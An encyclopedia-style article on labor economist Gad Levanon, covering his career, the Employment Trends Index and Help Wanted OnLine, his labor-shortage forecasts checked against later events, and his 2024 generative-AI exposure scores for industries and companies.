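# Gad Levanon: labor economist at The Conference Board and the Burning Glass Institute

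## Education, posts and places of publication

Gad Levanon is a labor economist who studies the US job market. Since early 2022 he has been chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a nonprofit research center that analyzes job advertisements and career histories. Before that he spent about 18 years at The Conference Board, a business research organization in New York, where he created a monthly index of where employment is heading and ran a count of online job advertisements. Much of his recent work is about how generative AI (AI that produces content such as text, code and images) affects office jobs.

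Employers and reporters mostly ask Levanon which jobs will go, and how soon. On the February 2024 podcast *Gad Levanon on What GenAI Means for Jobs in the Future*, Tony Lee of SHRM, the US association of human resources managers, asked what companies should tell employees who fear that AI will replace them. Levanon replied that employers will cut many kinds of jobs, though they can reduce staff by not hiring and letting people leave. He did not expect mass unemployment, and he had not yet seen major layoffs caused by generative AI alone. Two years later, in slides for a conference talk in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, Levanon (2026) wrote that AI was "starting to eliminate office jobs" while blue-collar employers ran short of workers. In *Global Salon*, a December 2026 interview for Global Finance magazine, Daly (2026) asked him which sectors would lose jobs. He named back-office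 work first, along with white-collar jobs in finance, consulting, law and accountancy, and said that physical work would be much less protected in five to ten years.

His standing with this audience predates the AI question. It comes from two decades of commenting on employment figures for business readers and from a forecasting award in 2016.

### Career

Levanon earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Tel Aviv University and his PhD in economics at Princeton, according to his biographies from The Conference Board (*Gad Levanon, PhD*) and the Burning Glass Institute (*Gad Levanon*). The Org, a directory of company staff, adds that both Tel Aviv degrees were in economics. None of the three sources gives the years of his degrees or the subject of his Princeton dissertation. He also worked as an economist at the Bank of Israel, the country's central bank, before joining The Conference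 Board. The sources don't give dates for that job either, so it is unclear whether he held it before or after Princeton.

Levanon joined The Conference Board in about 2004, a date inferred from Lee's introduction on the SHRM podcast, which said he had joined the Burning Glass Institute two years earlier after 18 years at The Conference Board. His earliest dated job title is from June 2008, when he spoke as a senior economist in Daily Research News Online's *Employment Index Launched* (2008), a report on the new Employment Trends Index. By April 2010 he was associate director of macroeconomic research, according to Area Development's *Conference Board Reports Continued Growth in Employment Trends Index* (2010).

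In 2015 Levanon was a managing director at The Conference Board, which described his post in two ways. *Job Expansion Continues to Surprise* (Levanon, 2015), his June comment on the government's jobs report, gives his area as "Economic Outlook & Labor Markets". A November release (The Conference Board, 2015) gives it as "Macroeconomic and Labor Market Research".

By May 2019 he was chief economist for North America, the title The Conference Board (2019) gave him when it announced a data partnership. He may have had the title somewhat earlier, since it also appears in *Companies Adopting New Approaches for Expanding Talent Pool*, an undated article from the Connecticut business association CBIA, written when unemployment was heading for its lowest level since the 1960s. The conference organizer UNLEASH lists him as "chief US economist", presumably the same job, on its speaker page *Gad Levanon*.

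From 2020, his titles refer to the Labor Market Institute, which he founded within The Conference Board. He was its head in a May 2020 release by The Conference Board (2020) and its vice president in the August byline of *July's Jobs Report* (Levanon, 2020). In December 2021 he was head again, in Recruiting News Network's *Conference Board Employment Trends Index Increases in November* (2021). He probably held both titles at once, with vice president as his rank and head as his function. The Conference Board now lists him as "Former Vice President, Labor Markets".

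According to The Org, he started at the Burning Glass Institute in February 2022, which agrees with the podcast and leaves a gap of at most two months. Both employers' biographies also list him as an adjunct professor in New York University's economics department, but give no start date.

### The Conference Board and its Labor Market Institute

The Conference Board, founded in 1916, is a nonpartisan nonprofit with the US tax status of charities and educational bodies. It calls itself a "member-driven think tank", and its members are businesses. Its sources of income include their support and data sales. In its advertisement for a *Senior Economist, Global Indicators & Labor Markets*, a post with many of Levanon's old duties, it seeks someone who can expand the "revenue potential" of the economic indicators.

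Executives are therefore the first readers of this research and often its subjects. For a 2020 study of labor shortages that Levanon led, The Conference Board surveyed more than 200 human resources executives about their unfilled jobs and released the results free to the press and the public. The announcement, *Record Blue-Collar Labor Shortages Will Continue Through 2030*, has one heading for how "Workers Benefit" and another for how "Companies Agonize". Rising pay appears under both, as a gain for workers and a squeeze on companies' profits. The research questions in this work reflect the employer's point of view, but the findings also include gains for workers.

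No biography gives the date when Levanon founded the Labor Market Institute. The Conference Board's *US Labor Shortages* calls it the "Labor Market Institute" in the note on its authors and the "Labor Markets Institute" in the list of resources on the next page. According to the authors' note, Levanon as its head oversaw labor market analysis, US forecasting and the Help Wanted OnLine programs, which count online job advertisements. According to the later Conference Board advertisement, whoever oversees the institute supervises the Employment Trends Index and Help Wanted OnLine, manages economists and analysts, briefs members and policymakers, and is the organization's main spokesperson on labor topics. These duties fit a department with products to maintain and a public role, rather than a separate research institute.

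It also produced long reports. getAbstract's *Gad Levanon*, a page on a site that summarizes business reading, has five publications from his last years there:

- *Global Labor Market Outlook 2018*, on ways to counteract worker shortages
- *Blue-Collar Worker Shortages* (2018), with Frank Steemers, on doing business with higher labor costs
- *US Labor Shortages* (2020)
- *COVID-19's Biggest Legacy* (2021), on remote work after the pandemic
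- *Mind the Gap* (2021), on why racial wage gaps were growing

Levanon had written about labor supply before. A footnote in The Conference Board study cites his 2011 report with Ben Cheng and Jeremy Goldman on workers who delay retirement.

### The Burning Glass Institute and the company with a similar name

Burning Glass Technologies, whose chief executive was Matt Sigelman, sold job market data drawn from hundreds of millions of job postings. In May 2019 the company became a data source for Help Wanted OnLine, and The Conference Board quoted both Levanon and Sigelman in the announcement. Levanon's program was using data from Sigelman's company almost three years before he joined Sigelman's institute.

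The company was later called Emsi Burning Glass. Sigelman moved from chief executive to chairman in late 2021, according to Lightcast's *Welcoming New CEO Chris Kibarian* (2022). The firm took the name Lightcast around the start of July 2022, its chief economist wrote in *Data Is in Our DNA* (Taska, 2022). Sigelman founded the Burning Glass Institute that year, according to Guild's conference biography, *Matt Sigelman*, and is its president. Levanon works for the institute, not Lightcast.

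Futuro Health's podcast page *Matt Sigelman, President of The Burning Glass Institute* describes the institute as a nonprofit research center that serves employers, workers, educators and policymakers. In recruiting material such as *Data Scientist*, the institute calls itself a "data laboratory". It mainly uses job postings, which show what employers ask for, and career histories, which its researchers take from online résumés and social media profiles. The histories let researchers follow a person from job to job, which they could not do with a count of vacancies. The institute contrasts this method with job-quality rankings that rely on "self-reported data or surveys". The contrast is overstated, because résumés and profiles are also self-reported, and some workers have neither.

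The institute's research page names partners but lists no funding amounts. They include Harvard Business School, the Schultz Family Foundation, SHRM, and Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. The institute worked with Business Roundtable to analyze the wages and careers of 16 million people at the largest US employers, and concluded that these companies offer their workers "considerable mobility". Business Roundtable had an interest in that conclusion, which does not make it wrong but is a reason to check who the partner was when reading the institute's joint reports.

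Newspapers are the other large audience. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* collects coverage from July 2022 to October 2026, including 17 items from The Wall Street Journal. The collection covers the whole institute, and many items concern colleges, degree requirements or the ranking of employers, so it shows the institute's reach more than Levanon's own.

### Reports at the institute that are not about AI

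The Burning Glass Institute biography lists 14 reports under Levanon's name. One is a 2024 report on generative AI and another a 2025 report on young graduates. The other twelve are these:

- *The Through-the-Looking-Glass Recovery*: why employment in some industries would not come back after the pandemic.
- *The American Opportunity Index*: a scorecard of how well large companies advance their workers; the 2023 edition followed 4.72 million employees at 396 companies.
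- *How Skills Are Disrupting Work* (2022): which skills were spreading fastest through job postings between 2015 and 2021.
- *Women's Work*: how the growth in women's college attainment will add to blue-collar labor shortages.
- *Cities on the Tech Frontier*: a comparison of regions by the share of leading-edge skills in the local workforce.
- *America's Tech Hubs Are Multiplying*: how people who leave the West Coast technology giants build up newer centers such as Austin and Boise.
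- *U.S. Labor Market Outlook*: six issues between November 2022 and August 2024.

AI is a minor subject in this list. *New Report Highlights the Four Skill Sets Transforming Work* (2022), the announcement of the skills report by the Business-Higher Education Forum, one of its partners, lists four skill sets that one in eight job postings required: AI and machine learning, cloud computing, product management, and social media.

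The outlooks are the closest to his old work. The institute presented the first, *U.S. Labor Market Outlook November 2022* (Levanon, 2022), as a quarterly, but issues came out about every four months. Readers can check the forecasts against later issues. According to the Burning Glass Institute's summary, the December 2023 forecast was for "no landing", meaning no recession but inflation still above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target through 2024. The reasoning was that immigration and high participation had swelled the workforce in 2023, but both would fade, and a tight labor market would keep wages and prices rising. Unemployment might even stop rising or start to fall.

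By August 2024 the institute was reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.5 to 4.3 percent in a year, partly because immigration and labor force participation had kept adding workers. The economy was still growing, as predicted, but the assumption about labor supply had proved wrong. In its August issue, the institute warned that the risk of recession would probably keep rising unless monetary policy changed.

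### Where he publishes

According to both employers' biographies, Levanon contributes regularly to Forbes and often writes opinion pieces for other national outlets, but neither biography names an article. UNLEASH describes his Forbes work in the past tense. "The Fed doesn't have a choice anymore. Get ready for a recession", published by CNN Business on October 7, 2022, is probably one of his opinion pieces. The Burning Glass Institute lists it in its press coverage without a byline, so the attribution to him is a guess.

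Levanon's years at The Conference Board are better documented, largely through his short commentary on the monthly jobs figures. His comment on the July 2020 report, subtitled "The Reopening's Last Gasp", came out on August 7, the day the government released the figures. He also kept a blog there. *American Productivity* (2015), an Investing.com column, discussed his 2015 post "The New Normal in the US Is Slower Than You Think" and interpreted his argument as implying US growth of only 1 to 2 percent a year, far below what the Federal Reserve and the markets then expected.

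He now writes on LinkedIn and Substack. He told SHRM that he writes many LinkedIn posts and has ChatGPT correct them because he is an immigrant and not a native English speaker. He also uses it for ideas. When he asks what a trend might imply, it usually gives five or six possibilities, of which he finds about three good and two new to him.

The Substack posts are longer and built around charts. In the undated post *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, Levanon compares official output figures up to the third quarter of 2025 with official employment figures to see which industries are growing without hiring. He calls the result "an early read rather than a definitive study". The post uses statistics that any reader can download, unlike the institute's work on career histories.

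## Employment indicators, job advertisements and labor-shortage forecasts

The two indicators Levanon oversaw at The Conference Board and his forecasts of a labor shortage were meant to signal changes in the job market before they appeared in the employment figures. Later events allow a fairly detailed check of how well the indicators and forecasts worked.

### The Employment Trends Index

The Employment Trends Index (ETI) is a leading indicator, meaning a statistic that tends to turn before the thing it predicts, in this case total payroll employment. It combines eight monthly series, which The Conference Board (2025) lists as follows:

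- the share of consumers who say jobs are "hard to get"
- initial claims for unemployment insurance
- the share of small firms with positions they cannot fill
- employment in the temporary-help industry
- the share of part-time workers who are part-time involuntarily
- job openings
- industrial production
- inflation-adjusted sales in manufacturing and trade

The index does not include payroll employment. As investingLive's *US October employment trends 112.2 vs 110.4 prior* (2021) points out, its data are already public, so any value it adds must come from combining them. A single series can jump for reasons unrelated to hiring, and combining eight cancels some of that noise.

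To build a composite index, The Conference Board's economists usually take each component's monthly change, reverse the sign for components that fall in good times (such as unemployment claims), give less weight to components that normally swing a lot, and add up the results. The example below applies this method to three components, using invented figures.

| Component | Last month | This month | Change, sign adjusted | Typical monthly swing | Weight | Contribution |
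|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment claims | 200,000 | 210,000 | −4.9% | 6% | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| Temporary-help jobs | 2,500,000 | 2,510,000 | +0.4% | 1% | 0.6 | +0.24 |
| Jobs "hard to get" | 15% | 14% | +1 point | 2 points | 0.3 | +0.30 |

Each weight is inversely proportional to the typical swing. The contributions add up to +0.05 percent, so an index of 100 would rise to 100.05. Claims rose by 10,000, but they often move that much in this invented economy, and two small improvements elsewhere outweigh the rise.

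According to The Conference Board, a rise in the index means employment is likely to grow, and a turning point means the trend in jobs will change "in the coming months". The release gives no fixed lead time and no rule for how large a fall counts as a turning point. The newest reading is partly an estimate, because The Conference Board has to estimate recent figures for sales and industrial production. Revisions can be large. investingLive's *US employment trends index 110.35 vs 110.68 prior* (2021) gives the September 2021 reading as 110.35, but a month later it had been revised to 109.68. That 0.67-point revision is more than three times the 0.19-point rise that Georgia CEO's *The Conference Board Employment Trends Index Edged Up Again in February* (2026) reports for February 2026.

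The Conference Board says each of the eight components "has proven accurate in its own area", but its release includes no test of the index as a whole. Individual readings have a mixed record. In November 2015, according to The Conference Board's *Conference Board ETI Decreased in November* (2015), five of the eight components fell and the index had its largest one-month decline since the Great Recession, but no recession followed. After the index fell again in August 2016, Levanon read it as "consistent with moderating job growth" and added that even moderate growth would keep tightening the labor market while baby boomers retired. His reading was a better guide, since unemployment continued to fall for three more years.

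The Conference Board's economists made worse forecasts after he left. In *Employment Trends Index™ (ETI) Declined in October*, they expected a recession around the end of 2022. A year later, in Augusta CEO's *The Conference Board Employment Trends Index (ETI) Decreased in November* (2023), they forecast job losses from the second quarter of 2024 and unemployment of 4.3 percent in the second half. Unemployment did reach 4.3 percent in July 2024, but employers still added 254,000 jobs in September, according to a jobs commentary from CEPR, a Washington research center. The economists published these forecasts alongside the index, but its formula did not produce them. The forecasts do show that even the index's publishers were unsure, when it fell, whether to expect slower hiring or job losses.

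Readings from 2026 are no easier to use. The index edged up in February while payrolls fell by 92,000. It dropped in May, from 107.88 to 107.01, while payrolls grew by 172,000, according to investingLive's *Key Takeaways from the Conference Board Employment Trends Index (ETI)* (2026). A leading indicator can move against the current month's jobs figure and still be valid, but a reader needs several months of readings to distinguish a signal from random variation.

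### Help Wanted OnLine

The Conference Board started Help Wanted OnLine (HWOL), its count of online job ads, in May 2005 to replace its Help Wanted Advertising Index, which measured newspaper ads from 1951 to 2008. Levanon led the program, but Marketplace's *What online job listings tell us about the economy* (2014) credits June Shelp, a vice president at The Conference Board, with developing the online index.

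In *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data*, Federal Reserve economists Cajner and Ratner (2016) wrote that Help Wanted Online (HWOL) then collected ads from more than 16,000 online sources, removed duplicates and added up the postings from the middle of one month to the middle of the next. The government's survey of job openings, JOLTS, instead asks employers how many positions they are actively trying to fill on the last business day of the month, however they recruit. One ad may stand for several openings, and HWOL includes ads for contract workers, whom JOLTS leaves out. Vacancies are also a poor measure of hiring. Cajner and Ratner cite earlier research in which 42 percent of hiring took place at establishments that had reported no vacancy at the start of the month.

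JOLTS job openings and HWOL ads moved together until about 2012. Between the end of 2012 and the end of 2015, openings rose by 48 percent and ads by only 9 percent. Cajner and Ratner suspected that the gap came from a pricing change at Craigslist, one of the five largest job boards, which had let employers post for free in most cities and was introducing a $25 fee one group of cities at a time. They treated the staggered introduction as a natural experiment and compared ads in 52 metropolitan areas before and after the fee, using cities without a price change in the same month as the control. Their model also allowed for employers who switched to another board, since HWOL would probably have counted those ads too.

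They estimated that the fees had lowered the total number of ads by 12 percent by the end of 2015, and the number of new ads by 22 percent. After they adjusted the ad count for the long-term move online, the fees explained about a quarter of the gap with JOLTS. The rest remained unexplained, and anyone who relied on the ads alone would have missed most of a hiring boom. The problem continued into 2016. Sotherland and Hershbein (2016) noted in *Labor Economists Scratch Their Heads At The Curious Case of Craigslist* that HWOL had fallen by 15 percent in less than a year while the economy was still adding jobs.

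The Conference Board has since changed the measure twice. In December 2018 it introduced an HWOL Index with less "non-economic noise", according to its *Online Labor Demand Rises in October*. In 2019 Burning Glass Technologies became the only supplier of the ads, and The Conference Board recalculated the older figures to match. Online ads overrepresent skilled office work, so they are a weak gauge of the manual jobs in Levanon's best-known forecast.

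### Why Levanon expected a shortage of manual workers

Levanon and three co-authors set out the argument most fully in *US Labor Shortages* (2020), where The Conference Board supports each step with population and employment figures:

1. Baby boomers retire. The number of retirees grew by about 400,000 a year before the Great Recession and by about 1.2 million a year after 2011.
2. The working-age population stops growing. In 2000 the US had about 2 million more 17-year-olds than 64-year-olds. The gap was down to 720,000 by 2011, and the authors expected it to be close to zero in the 2020s.
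3. More of the young take degrees. Between 2022 and 2027 the working-age population with a bachelor's degree would grow by 11.6 percent, and the population without one would shrink by 4.7 percent.
4. Demand for manual work holds up. Retirees go on consuming almost as much as before, online shopping needs warehouse workers and drivers, and output per worker in manufacturing had barely risen since 2010.
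5. Few graduates want manual jobs, so employers cannot fill them at the pay they offer. Wages rise and profits fall.

Employers complain about hiring in every kind of market. Even in 2009 and 2010, the worst job market since the 1930s, 10 percent of small firms said they had positions that were hard to fill. Levanon and his co-authors knew this but argued that "this time is different". In their survey of 225 business leaders, 85 percent of companies in mostly blue-collar industries had trouble recruiting, against 64 percent in mostly white-collar ones (62 percent in the body of the same report). Their stronger evidence was unemployment by occupation, which does not depend on employers' reports. Unemployment was close to its 2007 level among managers and professionals but well below it among manual workers.

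The authors agreed that raising wages was the most common remedy for a labor shortage but considered it insufficient, despite the textbook argument that a shortage ends when pay rises far enough. One employer can attract workers from another by paying more, but the country gets more labor only if more people work or more immigrants come. Otherwise, it has to produce more with the workers it has. Using official projections of who would be working, the authors calculated that employment would grow by 5.3 percent between 2018 and 2030, or about 0.4 percent a year. For GDP per person to rise by a modest 1.5 percent a year, productivity would have to grow by 1.7 percent a year, more than double its recent rate.

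Changes in immigration, labor force participation or productivity could therefore have made the forecast wrong. The authors thought that a large increase in immigration was unlikely in the politics of the time, and that productivity growth was unlikely to double.

### The forecasts of 2014 to 2019

Levanon began predicting labor shortages when unemployment was still high. In May 2014, with the rate at 6.7 percent, he and his co-authors predicted in *From a Buyer's Market to a Seller's Market* that it would reach 5.5 percent by late 2015 and might fall below 3.8 percent over the next 15 to 20 years. That September they published a longer report for The Conference Board, *From Not Enough Jobs to Not Enough Workers*, which predicted a shortage of skilled workers, higher wages and lower profits for 15 years. It also rated the risk of shortages in 464 US occupations and 266 industries, and changed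 the predicted date for 5.5 percent unemployment to mid-2015.

Unemployment reached 5.5 percent in February 2015. In The Conference Board's *Tightening U.S. Labor Market Continues to Surprise* (2015), Levanon said, "It turns out even we were too conservative," and called 4 percent "plausible by mid-2017". This time he was slightly early, as the rate was about 4.3 percent in mid-2017 and reached 4 percent the following year. By November 2019 it was 3.5 percent, a level he had thought possible within two decades but which arrived in little more than five years.

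These were good forecasts, made when many economists still worried about a lasting lack of jobs. Their accuracy is less convincing as evidence for the demographic theory behind them. Retirement is gradual, and unemployment fell so quickly in 2014 and 2015 largely because of what The Conference Board itself called "exceptional jobs growth".

Levanon's forecast for profits was more accurate than his forecast for pay. In July 2015 he expected healthy wage gains within a year, but in the 2020 report he and his co-authors conceded that overall wage growth was still well below its rate before the Great Recession, although manual workers' wages were already growing faster than they had then. Profits of nonfinancial companies fell, as he had forecast, and were down 17 percent between late 2014 and mid-2019.

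The emphasis also shifted from skilled workers in the 2014 report to people without degrees in *Blue-Collar Worker Shortages* (2018) and the 2020 report. An update, *Help Wanted*, appeared in 2016. Marketplace's *15 years of labor shortages predicted for the U.S. economy* (2016) noted that manufacturers, small businesses and technology firms had been complaining of shortages for several years. The later focus fits the third step of the argument better because the supply of graduates was growing.

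According to Levanon's biography on The Conference Board's site, he won the 2016 Consensus Economics award for accuracy in forecasting the US economy. The announcement, however, names The Conference Board (2017) as the winner. It quotes only one Conference Board executive, chief economist Bart van Ark, and does not mention Levanon. Consensus Economics, which surveys forecasters every month, judged predictions of GDP growth and consumer prices made between January 2015 and December 2016. Levanon may well have contributed to them, but the award went to the organization and did not cover employment, unemployment or labor shortages.

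### The pandemic and the Great Resignation

In the 2020 report, Levanon and his co-authors expected the labor market to tighten further over the next year. The pandemic, which no labor economist could fairly have been expected to foresee, ended the tightening within weeks. They had also written that a recession would relieve shortages for only a few years, and the rebound supported this. By November 2021, The Conference Board (2021) saw "no signs that severe labor shortages in the US are easing", although the economy still had 4.2 million fewer jobs than before the pandemic.

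Levanon explained this odd combination in a late-2021 interview with Global Finance, *The Great Resignation*, named after the wave of workers then quitting their jobs. He attributed it to the long decline in working-age population growth and to temporary causes: generous unemployment benefits, a burst of early retirements and a collapse in immigration. He expected the labor market to ease somewhat over the next several quarters but stay very tight. On inflation, he said that "team permanent" was winning the argument against those who thought it would pass. He expected several interest rate rises in 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised rates seven times that year.

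His monthly comments were more changeable. In October 2021, with the ETI flat since July, he blamed the Delta variant of the coronavirus and thought job growth might take a few months to regain its earlier pace. A month later the index had jumped, and he expected strong employment growth and an unemployment rate soon below 4 percent, which was the case by December, when the rate was 3.9 percent.

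### What happened after 2022

Levanon extended this argument after moving to the Burning Glass Institute, writing in *U.S. Labor Market Outlook* (2022) that the labor shortage was "not temporary" and would limit growth for the rest of the decade. He argued that it had created an economy in which "significant job growth and low inflation cannot coexist", because rapid hiring would push up wages and then prices. He concluded that the Federal Reserve would have to keep raising interest rates and that a recession was likely to start in 2023.

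No recession came. Levanon's July 2023 outlook, *Surging Ahead*, included a section on how labor supply was still growing. By September 2024, employers were hiring at a healthy pace while annual consumer price inflation was only about 2.4 percent, a combination he had ruled out.

In *Labor Shortages*, a set of slides for a business economists' conference, Levanon (2024) wrote that the labor market had cooled without an economic slowdown because immigration surged, more people joined the labor force and productivity grew faster. The 2020 report had identified all three as ways that shortages could ease. In the November 2022 outlook, he noted that arrivals at the border might already be numerous enough to reduce shortages significantly in construction and food services, but he did not change his forecast.

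Levanon and Steemers (2023) refined the part of the theory about education in *Women's Work*, arguing that shortages will be worst in manual and service jobs traditionally held by women because women's college attainment is growing so strongly. However, the 2020 report had suggested that better pay for manual work might draw young people away from college, and by 2022 Levanon was charting a fall in full-time enrollment among 18-to-20-year-olds, steeper for men than for women. If the decline lasts, the supply of workers without degrees will shrink more slowly than he projected.

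Then immigration policy changed. In his 2026 slides, Levanon wrote that immigration had kept the labor supply growing through 2024 and that "in 2025 the story changed". The working-age population had stopped growing, older workers were no longer delaying retirement, and he expected the blue-collar shortage to continue. One of the three routes had closed, which should have made workers scarcer and his original forecast plausible again.

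The national figures do not yet show the labor shortage Levanon forecasts. In *Delayed jobs report shows U.S. employers added…*, Wiseman (2025) reported for the Associated Press that unemployment had risen to 4.4 percent in September 2025, the highest since October 2021. In the summer of 2026, a Conference Board analyst described a "low-hire, low-fire" market in the monthly ETI release, according to HR Dive, a trade news site. Levanon's theory predicts slow job growth when workers run out, but job growth also slows when employers stop hiring. Unemployment helps to distinguish the two, since a general shortage of workers should push it down, and it has gone up since 2023. A shortage confined to manual work could still exist, with young graduates, whose unemployment he describes as high, pulling the average up. If so, unemployment in manual occupations should stay low, and wages there should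 keep rising faster than those of office workers.

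## Scoring occupations and companies for exposure to AI

When Levanon was forecasting labor shortages, he saw automation mainly as a way to relieve them. Generative AI shifted his attention to office jobs, where he had expected no shortage. In a 2024 report with SHRM, he scored industries and companies for their exposure to AI and predicted how that exposure would affect employment.

### Automation before ChatGPT

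Levanon was already using occupation scores in a blog post for The Conference Board, *Automation is making a comeback* (May 2019). US labor productivity had grown by less than 1 percent a year since 2010, and he suspected that cheap, plentiful labor had given employers little reason to automate. Now that workers were scarce, he expected employers to start automating. To test this, he used a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had given each occupation a probability of being automated within 10 to 20 years. He called occupations with a probability of 90 percent or more "highly automatable." Employment growth in these occupations fell sharply between 2012–2015 and 2015–2018, while growth in the others hardly changed.

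The result fits his argument, but it would also fit a shortage of workers. Levanon noted in the same post that automation would mostly affect jobs that need no degree, the same jobs employers were struggling to fill. Employment in those jobs could have slowed even without new automation. He welcomed automation, writing, "The timing could not be better." MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where Are the Robots?*, an article from around the start of 2020 based on a Conference Board survey, likewise treated fear of robots as a distraction from the lack of blue-collar workers.

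Clerical work was the exception. In a June 2021 chart, Levanon, Steemers and colleagues (2021) called office and administrative workers "the major target of automation in recent decades". The number of these workers had dropped in the previous two recessions and never recovered, but this time it had already returned to its pre-pandemic level.

### How the scores work

SHRM and the Burning Glass Institute published *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Workforce* at the start of February 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT was released. On its website, the institute lists Levanon as the author and thanks six other people for their support. He wrote it for heads of human resources, and much of it is advice on retraining and hiring.

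The scores start from the work of three researchers at Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania and New York University. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, explain their method, which has three ingredients:

- ten applications of AI, among them language modeling, image recognition, translation and strategy games
- 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness, which the US Department of Labor uses to describe more than 800 occupations
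- a crowd-sourced survey of how closely each application is related to each ability

For each ability, they add up its ten relatedness scores. An occupation's exposure is then the average over its abilities, with more weight on those it uses most:

exposure = sum of (ability score × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with a score of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with a score of 1. If a financial analyst's weights for them (prevalence times importance) are 4 and 1, the analyst's exposure is (6 × 4 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 5. A warehouse loader with weights of 1 and 4 gets (6 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. Without dividing by the sum of the weights, an occupation would score higher just for requiring more abilities. Levanon presents this step as an adjustment to a 2018 version of the method, though Felten and colleagues' later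 formula also has it.

In 2023 they made a version for language models by setting the weight of the other nine applications to zero. The new scores were almost perfectly correlated with the old ones (0.979), but the top of the list changed. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries had led the original ranking, while telemarketers and college teachers of English and foreign languages led the new one. Levanon does not specify which version he used, referring only to "common AI applications". His "GenAI exposure score" may therefore partly measure exposure to AI that plays games or recognizes speech, but the two versions are so highly correlated that switching to the language-model version would probably not move a bank far down the ranking.

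To get from occupations to companies, the institute used Lightcast's data on who worked where in 2021 and 2022. It averaged the occupation scores in each company, weighting each occupation by its share of the wage bill. Here is an invented company that employs the analysts and loaders from the example:

| Occupation | Employees | Pay | Wage bill | Share of wage bill | Exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
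| Analysts | 50 | $150,000 | $7.5 million | 75% | 5 | 3.75 |
| Loaders | 50 | $50,000 | $2.5 million | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |

The company scores 4.25 when jobs are weighted by wages, but would score only 3.5 if they were weighted by headcount, because half its employees are loaders. Levanon uses wages because an employer saves more if AI eliminates a well-paid job and gains more if AI makes a well-paid worker more productive. The score is therefore a better measure of how much of the payroll is exposed than of how many employees are.

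He describes a second rating, based on tasks. The institute's researchers broke occupations down into tasks and judged each by four criteria: whether it requires physical presence, how serious an error would be, how much thinking it demands, and whether it requires understanding cultural nuance. AI tools first assessed the tasks and sorted them into low, medium and high risk, and experts settled discrepancies. An occupation's risk was the average over its tasks. This method comes closer to what people do at work than a list of abilities does, but it relies on AI to judge what AI can do. The report includes no numerical results from the task-based rating.

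### The published rankings

Levanon's tables cover 28 industries and 36 large companies. These are some of the scores:

| Industry | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan brokers | 3.909 | Morgan Stanley | 3.913 |
| Law offices | 3.906 | Bank of America | 3.902 |
| Commercial banking | 3.865 | McKinsey | 3.862 |
| Software publishing | 3.780 | Google | 3.793 |
| Television broadcasting | 3.712 | Walmart | 3.399 |

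These numbers do not fit the scale in the method section, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. On that scale even Walmart, the lowest company in the table, would be 3.4 standard deviations above average. An average of occupation scores also can't be higher than the highest occupation score, which is 1.926, for telemarketers, in Felten and colleagues' language-model list. The tables probably show unstandardized scores.

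The mistake, if it is one, doesn't change the ranking, because standardizing shifts and stretches every score in the same way. But it makes the gaps between scores hard to interpret. Morgan Stanley's score is 15 percent higher than Walmart's, but that doesn't mean Morgan Stanley is 15 percent more exposed. The top ten companies are all within 0.07 of each other and the report gives no margin of error, so it matters little which bank comes first.

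According to the Burning Glass Institute's *NYT*, its summary of a New York Times article on the same research, banks and technology firms spend 60 to 80 percent of their payroll on jobs that generative AI is likely to affect. In retail, restaurants and transportation, the share is under 20 percent. These shares depend on the institute's cutoff for counting a job as affected, which the summary does not explain.

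Quartz reprinted the rankings' top ten industries and employers as those that "will see the most disruption from AI", and BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, listed accountants and mortgage brokers among the most vulnerable. Tech Brew's *Banking, legal, and tech jobs most at risk for AI disruption* (2024) reported Levanon's view that the job losses would be temporary. HR Dive covered the report alongside other forecasts, including one by Cognizant and Oxford Economics that AI might displace 9 percent of the US workforce. Levanon gave no such figure, which makes his forecast harder to check than his earlier ones for unemployment. The institute later put the company scores online as the *Company Generative AI Exposure Rankings*, which readers can browse by industry.

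### Exposed to help or to replacement

Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it does not imply that AI will replace anyone. Their example is the telemarketer, their most exposed occupation. The score is the same whether software could listen to a call and suggest replies to the telemarketer or could make the call itself.

Levanon's report divides the effects of AI into three kinds. AI automates jobs that need little expertise, such as graphic design work that mainly involves revising existing content. It augments others, such as software engineering, where engineers use ChatGPT to write and debug sections of code. And it transforms some altogether, as when HR staff leave routine questions to AI and become coaches. But the scores do not use this division, and elsewhere in the report he lists software developers among the occupations "at high risk". He also predicts a surge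 in growth for Silicon Valley, although software publishing and computer programming are among his most exposed industries. Both can be true, since the companies that sell AI may prosper while cutting programmers, but one can't tell from exposure scores which effect will be larger.

Seamans (2024), one of the creators of the scores, wrote in *Occupational Exposure to AI*, a set of slides for a business economists' conference, that AI would create some jobs and destroy others but mostly change existing ones. The slides also describe wide differences within a single occupation, which an occupation score hides. Later research at Levanon's own institute, *Beyond the Binary* (Sigelman, Francis and colleagues, 2026), used millions of job postings and found that the jobs with the most automation also had the most augmentation, which makes it even harder to sort jobs into winners and losers.

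The ranking also depends on which technology the researchers count. SHRM's own 2025 study found that blue-collar, service and support roles may be hit hardest, according to HR Brew's *SHRM research finds nearly 20 million jobs are at risk for displacement* (2025). Levanon had written that blue-collar workers "may be the least harmed". The SHRM study covered routine work that robots and other software can do, as CIO Dive reported, whereas Levanon was looking at generative AI, which can't do physical work. The two findings are compatible, but an HR manager who read only the headlines would have received opposite advice from the same organization within 15 months.

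### Layoffs first, hiring later

Levanon's forecast for the whole economy has seven steps, which he thought might take a decade or more:

1. AI makes workers more productive.
2. Demand for goods and services grows more slowly than productivity.
3. Companies have more workers than they need and lay some off.
4. Payroll costs fall and profits rise.
5. Competition forces companies to cut prices.
6. Households can afford more, and demand recovers.
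7. Companies hire again.

He hedged the last step, writing that employment would rebound "at least somewhat".

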